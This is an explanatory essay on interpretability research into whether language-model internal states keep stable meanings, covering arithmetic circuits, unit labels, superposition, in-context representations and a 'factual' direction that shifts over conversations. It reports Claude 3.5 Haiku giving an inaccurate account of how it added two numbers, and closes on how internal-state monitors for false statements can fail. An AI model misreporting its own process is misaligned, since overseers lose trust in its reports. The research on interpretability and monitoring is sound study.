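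Switching off a neuron doesn't test its content very well. It shows that the model relies on the neuron for certain problems, but switching off a neuron that merely kept the later layers working on those problems would have the same effect. A better test would be to activate the neuron during a problem with a different answer and check whether the scores shift towards 150 to 180. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, so the model may divide up the problems in ways that people wouldn't recognise.

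The problems that Llama got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. A shortage of applicable rules therefore does not explain the errors.

### Rough size and last digit

Researchers have also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second model to imitate Haiku's MLPs using *features*, components that are inactive most of the time and often respond to something recognisable. Then they followed the effects of one feature on another.

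"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two main routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. On one, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two routes together determine the answer.

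Unlike the school method, this method doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens. The last digit is enough to correct the rough sum as long as that sum is off by less than 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1.

The feature for "6 and 9" is like an entry in a table of sums. There is a reason why a network might need such entries. Imagine a single unit that should be active whenever two digits add up to 5. Before any threshold, its activation is one amount that depends on the first digit plus another that depends on the second. Write *s*(1, 4) for its activation with the digits 1 and 4. Then

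*s*(1, 4) + *s*(2, 3) = *s*(1, 3) + *s*(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A network with units of this kind therefore needs an intermediate step, and units for particular pairs of digits can provide it.

On this account, Haiku has one part that adds approximate sizes and another that adds last digits. The two parts have different contents, such as "about 36" and "ends in 6". The researchers tested this division by reversing the sign of some features' activity. When they reversed the features for a last digit, the last-digit route failed but the approximate-size route mostly kept working. Reversing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect.

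The resulting answers only partly fit the proposed contents. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as though the model had added 9 and 9 in the units. Suppressing those for "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would give 92. The researchers warned against reading much into these numbers. We wouldn't expect neat results, because reversing a feature's sign may put the model into a state that it never enters by itself, and nobody has a firm idea what such a state would represent. The second model also reproduced Haiku's internal activity with an error of about 22%, so it could be missing some of what Haiku does.

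### The same feature in a journal citation

The feature for "6 and 9" is also active in texts that aren't written as sums. One is a table of astronomical measurements. The earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one began 6 minutes past the hour, so it should end at about 45 minutes past. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year comes next. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

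The feature can be read as always standing for the same thing, a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9, while other features represent what the numbers count, as in Shea's account of the sense of number for dots and tones. This is simpler than saying that the feature's content changes with the text, so that it stands for the last digit of a sum in one place, a minute in another and a year in a third.

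An intervention favours the simpler view. The researchers had identified features for "6 and 9" and "9 and 9" from plain sums. When they replaced the first with the second in the citation, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. If the features had stood for something else in citations, there would be no reason to expect the year to end in 8. This is good evidence, because the content that the researchers found in one kind of text predicted the result in another, but it is one example. The "6 and 9" feature may also be active in some texts that involve no addition of 6 and 9, and the researchers said only that there is often such an addition.

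The features can also play two roles within one text. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 tend to make the model write "9", but they also contribute to the multiplication by 3 that gives the correct answer, 27. Features for the type of expression help determine which effect prevails. The features for 4 + 5 can have the same content in both roles, just as Shea's colour cells represent the same property for two stages of vision.

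### Six months after August

The most thorough test of whether an adder keeps its content across tasks is the more recent *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). It tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as what month is six months after August, similar questions about days of the week and hours of the day, and plain sums.

The model's states for the names of months form a circle, so it might add months the way the small network adds on a cycle. To find the month six months after August, it would start at 240 degrees and add 180, which leads to 60 degrees, or February. It could also count August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. We can't tell from the model's answers which method it uses, because both methods give the same month.

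The intermediate states can distinguish the two methods. On the first, three months after December and three months after the following December would both produce the state for March. On the second, the states would stand for 15 and 27. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, with linear maps trained separately for each task, to find where the model stores the result of the addition. They found it at the MLP of layer 18, then copied it from one task to another.

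Copying the result of a sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months often made the model answer "February", about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. For days and hours, the success rate was lower, but at least 40%. Copying the result from a question about months into a plain sum made the model write the expected number, such as 14, more than 60% of the time, and it never wrote a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, led to different numbers. Even when the model answered a question about months wrongly, this method recovered the correct sum in 63% of the interventions. For example, the model might have correctly reached 30 for twenty months after October and then failed to turn 30 into June.

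Llama seems to contain an adder whose output stands for the same number whether a later part of the model gives that number as the answer or converts it to a month. Converting 14 to February is a separate sub-task, and Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the model does it.

The 60% includes cases in which the model wrote a number 100 too large, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in questions about months, because these sums are always small. If so, the state stands only for something like "ends in 14". That would be enough to answer a question about months, but writing down a sum also requires the hundreds, which the copied state doesn't supply. The mismatch arises because the researchers moved the state between tasks, so it doesn't count against the explanation of either task.

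### Inside the shared adder

Addition in layer 18 depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off the MLP's other neurons instead reduced accuracy only to 86%, mostly through errors with large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which works on one circle. For example, the neurons in one group are active at intervals of 5, and their combined output points to the sum's position on the circle that repeats after 5. For 18 + 4, the circles for 2, 5, 10 and 20 should indicate remainders of 0, 2, 2 and 2.

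These groups are partial adders. Each receives information about the two numbers and produces the sum's remainder on one circle. Two neurons indicate whether the sum is odd or even, and they show how the results combine. When the researchers switched off only these two, the model gave more weight to numbers next to the right answer, which are odd when the answer is even. We would expect this if the later layers use the pair to determine whether the sum is odd or even and the other groups to determine its approximate position.

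Moving the results along the circles also changed the model's answers as expected, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times as large as usual. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the work by the company Goodfire, where some of the researchers are based, therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The later layers may get some of their information about the sum from states outside these circles, and those states could outweigh a change to circles of normal size.

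### Sums, code and stories

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether a model uses the same neurons when an arithmetic problem appears in a different form. They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as plain arithmetic, as Python code and as short stories. In the largest model, from the middle onwards, many of the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer were the same in all three forms, and these shared neurons mostly followed the same types of rule. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions.

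The result suggests that these neurons have the same meaning for later parts of the model in a story as in a sum. It is weaker evidence that the neurons do the adding, because some are in the last layers, where their activity already favours one answer. Copying that activity may just copy the answer. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models by restoring the activity of the units important for sums in numerals. The problems on which this helped most were also the ones the models tended to get right.

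### One adder, several or none

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. The studies above support three readings: the model has one adder, several partial adders, or no adder but many rules that together produce sums. Differences between the models studied can't fully explain this disagreement, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia, and so did Nikankin and colleagues.

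Part of the disagreement is about how finely to divide the model. A neuron that is active when the sum leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5 looks like a rule if we examine it alone. Together with the other neurons in its group, it helps produce a position on a circle, which makes the group a partial adder. The groups together give enough information to identify the sum, so we can call them one adder. Dividing that adder into groups, and the groups into neurons, gives a more detailed explanation, just as dividing a binary adder into transistors does.

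But the readings differ over whether some state stands for the sum before the model has settled on an answer. If every rule acts directly on the scores of the possible answers, no such state is needed. Plain sums are a poor test of this, because a state that stands for 14 and a state that merely makes the model write "14" have the same effect. *Sketchpad* (2026) took a small model that handles images and text, and shifted its state after layer 20 towards the average state for another result. This changed the answer to that result in 79 of 80 addition steps. The same shift changed 31 answers after layer 18, 38 after layer 19, and none at any layer up to 15. This shows which layers carry the result, but not whether the state represents a sum or is already an instruction to write the answer.

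A question about months separates these possibilities. Rules that favour writing "14" wouldn't help the model reach "February", because it never has to write "14" along the way, but a later part of the model can convert a state that stands for 14 into a month. The successful swaps between sums and months are therefore the best evidence for a single adder, at least in Llama 3.1 8B and with small numbers. The same reasoning applies to the 9 in "(4 + 5) * 3", although that evidence comes from a single problem.

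Experiments support the partial adders by disrupting one aspect of a sum while leaving another intact. In Haiku, they disrupt the last digit but not the rough size, and in Llama they disrupt whether the sum is odd or even. The two models may not divide the work in the same way. Haiku's features for rough size need not correspond to a circle, and almost none of the features found represent the complete answer until the last layers. If the models do differ, Haiku's partial adders might never combine into a state that represents the sum, or might do so only where the model has to output the result.

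The rules are best supported for hard sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues, and Feucht and colleagues all chose numbers that the models handle as single tokens. Some models instead read each digit as a separate token and need a way to combine the digits. *Clustering and Alignment* mentions small transformers that process the digits separately, using different algorithms for different positions.

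A model that writes its answer from left to right also has to account for carries from places it hasn't written yet. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models do this by looking only one digit ahead. This is enough for 342 + 216, where the tens digits add up to 5, so there is no carry and the answer begins with 5. For 348 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The units do produce one, and the answer is 604, but the tens digits alone don't determine whether it begins with 5 or 6. They found that the rule works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more, where the carries are more complicated. An adder that passed a state representing the carry from each place to the next would not have this limit.

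## Evidence that contents shift inside trained models

Llama's adder seems to produce states that stand for the same number in a plain sum and in a question about months. Other states in trained networks appear to stand for different things in different texts, or even at different points in one conversation. Such a state can still belong to a task-decompositional explanation if the sub-system that uses it tracks the variation. To find out whether it does, we need to know how the state arises and what later parts of the network do with it. Most of the experiments examine only one of these.

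### A unit with three apparent meanings

A common way to label a unit is to find what the texts that activate it most have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated unit 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, the unit was most active for historical events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. With sentences from novels, it was most active when a character took something out of a pocket or briefcase.

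Other units behaved like unit 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 25 units at random and showed annotators the ten sentences that activated each one most. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the units, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But the patterns changed with the collection of texts, and units averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as units did.

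This is partly because each collection covers a narrow range of sentences. Suppose a unit responds to the number of names in a sentence. The questions with the most names might be about songs, and the encyclopaedia sentences with the most names might be about battles. BERT also gives similar states to sentences on similar topics, so if the sentence that activates a unit most happens to be about a song, other sentences about songs will activate it almost as much, whatever the unit responds to. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

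Some units did have a constant relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by how active a unit was, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this was true of 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

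These results concern what activates a unit. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead labels certain units by the next word they make more likely, and argues that such labels should depend less on the choice of texts. The texts that most activated each of these units came from at least two collections, but the paper did not examine weaker activations, where a unit might behave differently.

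### Four explanations of a changing label

Suppose a unit is active for song titles in a collection of questions and for battles in a collection of articles. What the unit stands for may really change between the two. We can test this by copying a high activation from a question about a song into an article. If later parts of the model respond to the unit according to its changed content, the copied activation should make words about battles more likely.

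The label may instead have been wrong from the start. If the unit responds to names, "song titles" was inaccurate even for the questions. We can test this without a second collection by writing questions about songs without using any names, and questions full of names that have nothing to do with songs.

The label may also be too narrow, because the content is stable but more abstract than the label suggests. Someone who had studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for "6 and 9" only in journal citations might have labelled it as a step in finding a year. If a label is too narrow, the unit activates in every case the label covers and in others too, whereas a wrong label covers some cases that don't activate the unit. Copying helps here too, since a state with abstract content should make the same contribution everywhere.

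Finally, the unit may carry several contents at once, like the motor signal in the worm. If so, we should be able to disrupt one use of the unit without affecting another. For example, we could block the unit's effect on the part of the model that processes songs and see whether the model still handles battles normally.

### More features than units

A network may have more features to represent than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can represent the extra features by giving them overlapping patterns of activation, provided that each feature is rarely present. This is called *superposition*, and it can make features interfere with one another.

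For example, two units can represent three features:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 1 | 0 |
| Dice | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later unit can detect dice by multiplying the first activation by −0.5 and the second by 0.87 and adding the results. The sum is 1 for dice and −0.5 for poetry or snow, so if the unit replaces negative values with zero, it responds only to dice. But if a text mentions both poetry and dice, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the unit's sum is only 0.5. This interference does little harm if the two topics rarely occur together.

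The later part takes input from both units, and the pattern across them stands for dice every time. Unit 1 has the same activation for dice and for snow, so someone who examined only that unit might conclude that its content shifts. They would be mistaking one unit for the vehicle, just as we would if we asked which hour a single coordinate of a point on a clock stands for.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating every unit that responds to unrelated things as evidence of superposition. For example, the network that stored two digits as *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* had mixed units, even though two units are enough to store two digits separately. With or without superposition, we have to find the directions that later parts of the network read before we can say whether any content has changed.

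### Words that acquire a place on a grid

Superposition can make a stable content look unstable. In other experiments, the model's state for a word changes as it reads, apparently because the text gives the word a new role. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged 16 common words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid and produced a long sequence by moving repeatedly between neighbouring words. Llama 3.1 8B was given only the sequence and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

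Park and colleagues averaged the model's recent states for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough words, the plot showed the hidden grid. When the researchers used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest. Around layer 26, the two words were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

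To measure the fit, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words. For example, if the states for the chain apple–car–bird lay on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, the total would be 1 + 1 = 2. At positions 0, 2 and 1, it would be 4 + 1 = 5. In the experiments, the total reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy rose sharply.

An experiment with the days of the week suggests that the state for "apple" carries two contents, a fruit and a place on a grid, rather than having switched from the first to the second. Park and colleagues put the days in a new order on a ring. The two strongest directions in the model's states still showed the usual order, while the third and fourth showed the new one. The model's predictions followed the usual order at first and the new order later. So later parts of the model may have changed which content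 they used, much as the artificial network trained on moving dots used motion in one task and colour in the other.

There is some evidence that later parts of the model use the new positions. Park and colleagues shifted the state for the last word to the position of another word, using only the two strongest directions. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. On the ring, the figures were 61% and 20%. Park and colleagues concluded that the positions have some effect on predictions but don't fully explain them.

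Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the appearance of the hidden structure. The structure's role in the task is less clear, because the model can do the task without a map. According to *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), it can copy earlier word pairs. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model predicts "bird" when "apple" comes up again. Words that follow each other are always neighbours, so this always gives a valid answer. Disabling the attention heads that do the copying made the model much worse at the task. If copying fully explains how the model does the task, the grid is a by-product, and no later part of the model uses the state for "apple" as a representation of a position.

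Two later studies argue that the model does more than copy. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used a grid of 36 words and tested the model on unseen five-word walks. With a long enough context, the model still favoured neighbouring words on the grid. This is evidence against copying only if the individual steps were also new, because copying works one step at a time.

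In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words. When half of the text came from each, Llama's states showed both arrangements, in directions at right angles to each other. Copying the final state from a grid text into a ring text transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, and raised the scores of words that had never followed the current word in the ring text. But those word pairs may have occurred in the grid text, and a state from a late layer may already favour particular answers, so the copy could have transferred an answer rather than a representation of the grid. Adding the average difference between grid and ring states produced about 45% of the full effect, which is better evidence because this difference doesn't come from a single text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues concluded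 that the model probably both copies and represents the structure.

### New positions that later parts don't use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested more directly how well models use these states. They first reproduced the reorganisation in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. Then they asked for the next word in two ways. In the first, the model continued the sequence immediately. In the second, the sequence was part of a user's message, so several formatting tokens came between it and the answer. The states matched the hidden structure about equally well in both cases, but the models were much worse at the task in the second.

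In a harder test, Lepori and colleagues followed the sequence with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40% for rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, a model could get 33% by picking at random from the words that had appeared next to the given one. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule itself. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

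The states for the same words also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the original sequence. Tracking therefore seems to fail in two ways. After the gap, later parts make little use of positions that the earlier states still carry, and in the examples, the parts that produce new states for the words only partly preserve the positions. The explanation "the model builds a map and then consults it" would therefore be wrong about these tasks, even though researchers can see the map.

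### "Factual" answers over a conversation

Park and colleagues taught a model new roles for words. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in how a model represents whether an answer is true, which one would expect to be more stable. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed by a "yes" or a "no", and found a direction in activation space that separated the true answers from the false ones.

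Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. False answers to other questions then appeared on the "factual" side of the direction. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, so the direction may have represented only which answer was expected. They therefore looked for a direction that separated true from false answers both normally and on opposite day.

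They tested this new direction by replaying two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score on the direction from the true answer's. For example, if the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2 at the start, the difference is 5. If the scores are −1 and 2 at the end, the difference is −3, and the direction now classifies both answers wrongly.

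By the end of each conversation, the total difference had become negative for questions about that conversation's topic but stayed positive for general facts. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy was still 95% on general facts but fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

It seems simpler to suppose that the direction always stood for what is true according to the role the model is playing than that its meaning reversed during the conversation. If its meaning had simply reversed, the general facts would have reversed too. We would therefore have to say that the direction stands for truth in answers about sound and, at the same moment, for falsehood in answers about chakras. Someone playing the opposite-day game still believes that the sun is larger than the Earth and only says otherwise. But a character who claims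 to be a god holds different things to be true, at least within the fiction.

The other results fit this interpretation, which is close to the one Lampinen and colleagues favour. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the direction flipped with each change of speaker. When it only told a story, for example about a civilisation inside the sun, the direction changed much less. On this account, the content was stable and the label "factual" was wrong, since some true answers are not on the factual side. We could test this without a long conversation, for example by asking the model to play a medieval astronomer and checking whether "the sun goes round the Earth" moves to the factual side at once.

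The main experiment doesn't show how later parts of the model use the direction, because it measured the state after the answer was in the text. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues pushed the state just before the answer along a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. After the conversation about chakras, the same push made "no" more likely for questions on that topic, but after the conversation about consciousness it had its usual effect. So later parts don't always use this direction in the same way. We don't know whether the parts that produce the state had also reversed their code, in which case the later parts were tracking the change, or had not, in which case the later parts were misreading the state.

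The effects were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The reversal on opposite day also occurred in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, but Qwen3 answered the other questions too unreliably to be tested with the conversations.

### Contents fixed by relations to the outside

All of these tests look for content in what happens inside the model. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that the contents of AI systems depend on relations to things outside them, a kind of view called *externalism*. They think that existing versions of externalism rely too much on features of human beings, and want to generalise them to cover machines.

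Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't find this out from the program's weights. The bank explains that engineers trained it on millions of old cases until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. With different training data, the same initial network might have learned to assess people's political affiliations. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this causal history.

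A conversation doesn't change a model's weights or the history behind them. If that history fixes content, a direction that represented truth at the start of the conversation about chakras still represents truth at the end. On this view, when false answers appear on the "factual" side, the model is misrepresenting those answers rather than changing what the direction represents.

Externalism makes contents more stable, but it doesn't fix explanations that depend on them. Suppose old documents settle that "14" stands for twelve everywhere in the fence machine. The doubler still turns it into "28". We would say that the doubler misreads a twelve instead of saying that the numeral's content changes, but the machine still fails to double the sum. Externalism affects how we describe the mismatch between the two parts, and perhaps which part we blame for it.

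It also allows content to shift when nothing inside the system changes. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Similarly, if SmartCredit's owners began training it on records of who repaid their loans, its output might come to stand for the likelihood of repayment instead of an assessor's opinion, even if the weights hardly changed. Researchers could not detect this shift by intervening on the network.

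A model's training history is a less definite guide to what its intermediate states represent. Lucie asks what the output of a unit in the middle of SmartCredit, 13,483, means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. Training compared only the final score with the assessors' scores, so it connected the middle unit with creditworthiness only indirectly. Similarly, a language model learns from both honest statements and fiction, so its history may not determine whether the "factual" direction stands for truth or for what a character takes to be true.

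### Checking both sides of a state

A label based on one set of texts supports a claim about a component's task in other texts only if someone has checked that the content is stable there. The check has to compare what the producing part writes with what the using part reads.

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customers. Researchers study its email replies and find a direction along which the model's internal state is at +2 if the customer has paid and −2 if not. They propose that one part of the model computes whether the customer has paid and another uses the result to determine whether to send a reminder. They now want to know whether this also explains the model's replies in long chats.

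First, they write pairs of chats that differ only in whether the customer has paid, and record the state. This shows how the model produces it. Then they keep each chat the same, set the state to +2, and count how often the model sends a reminder compared with when they set it to −2. This shows how later parts use it. The results could combine in several ways:

| State if the customer has paid | Reminders at +2, compared with −2 | Conclusion about chats |
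|---|---|---|
| +2 | fewer | The label from the emails still holds. |
| −2 | more | The code has reversed, but later parts track it. |
| −2 | fewer | Later parts misread the state, which leads the model to send reminders to people who have paid. |
| +2 or −2 | no difference | Later parts don't use this state to decide about reminders. |

Recording the state alone can't show whether later parts track a reversal or misread it. Changing the state alone can't show whether a label still holds or later parts are misreading the state, because a +2 leads to fewer reminders in both cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues only recorded states. Lampinen and colleagues did both, but with different directions at different points in the text, so we can't combine their results to make these distinctions.

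The check doesn't assume the explanation it is testing, because the researchers know who has paid and can see whether a reply contains a reminder. They should use the same direction on both sides, since a flexible map could make almost any two codes appear to agree. The values they insert should come from real chats of the same kind, so that they don't put the model into a state it would never otherwise enter. Lepori and colleagues' results suggest also testing delays, for instance by mentioning the payment early in the chat and asking about the order much later.

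No one can test every kind of text, and passing a test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee passing it in another. For example, anyone who had tried Lampinen and colleagues' push only after the conversation about consciousness would have concluded that its effect was stable.

Some companies may also want to monitor a model with a classifier that reads its internal states, for example to detect false statements. The classifier is another user of those states. If it learned the code from emails, it will be wrong about chats in which the code has reversed, even if the model's own parts adjust to the reversal perfectly. Its makers therefore have to test it on the kind of conversations it will monitor, regardless of what they have found about the model.
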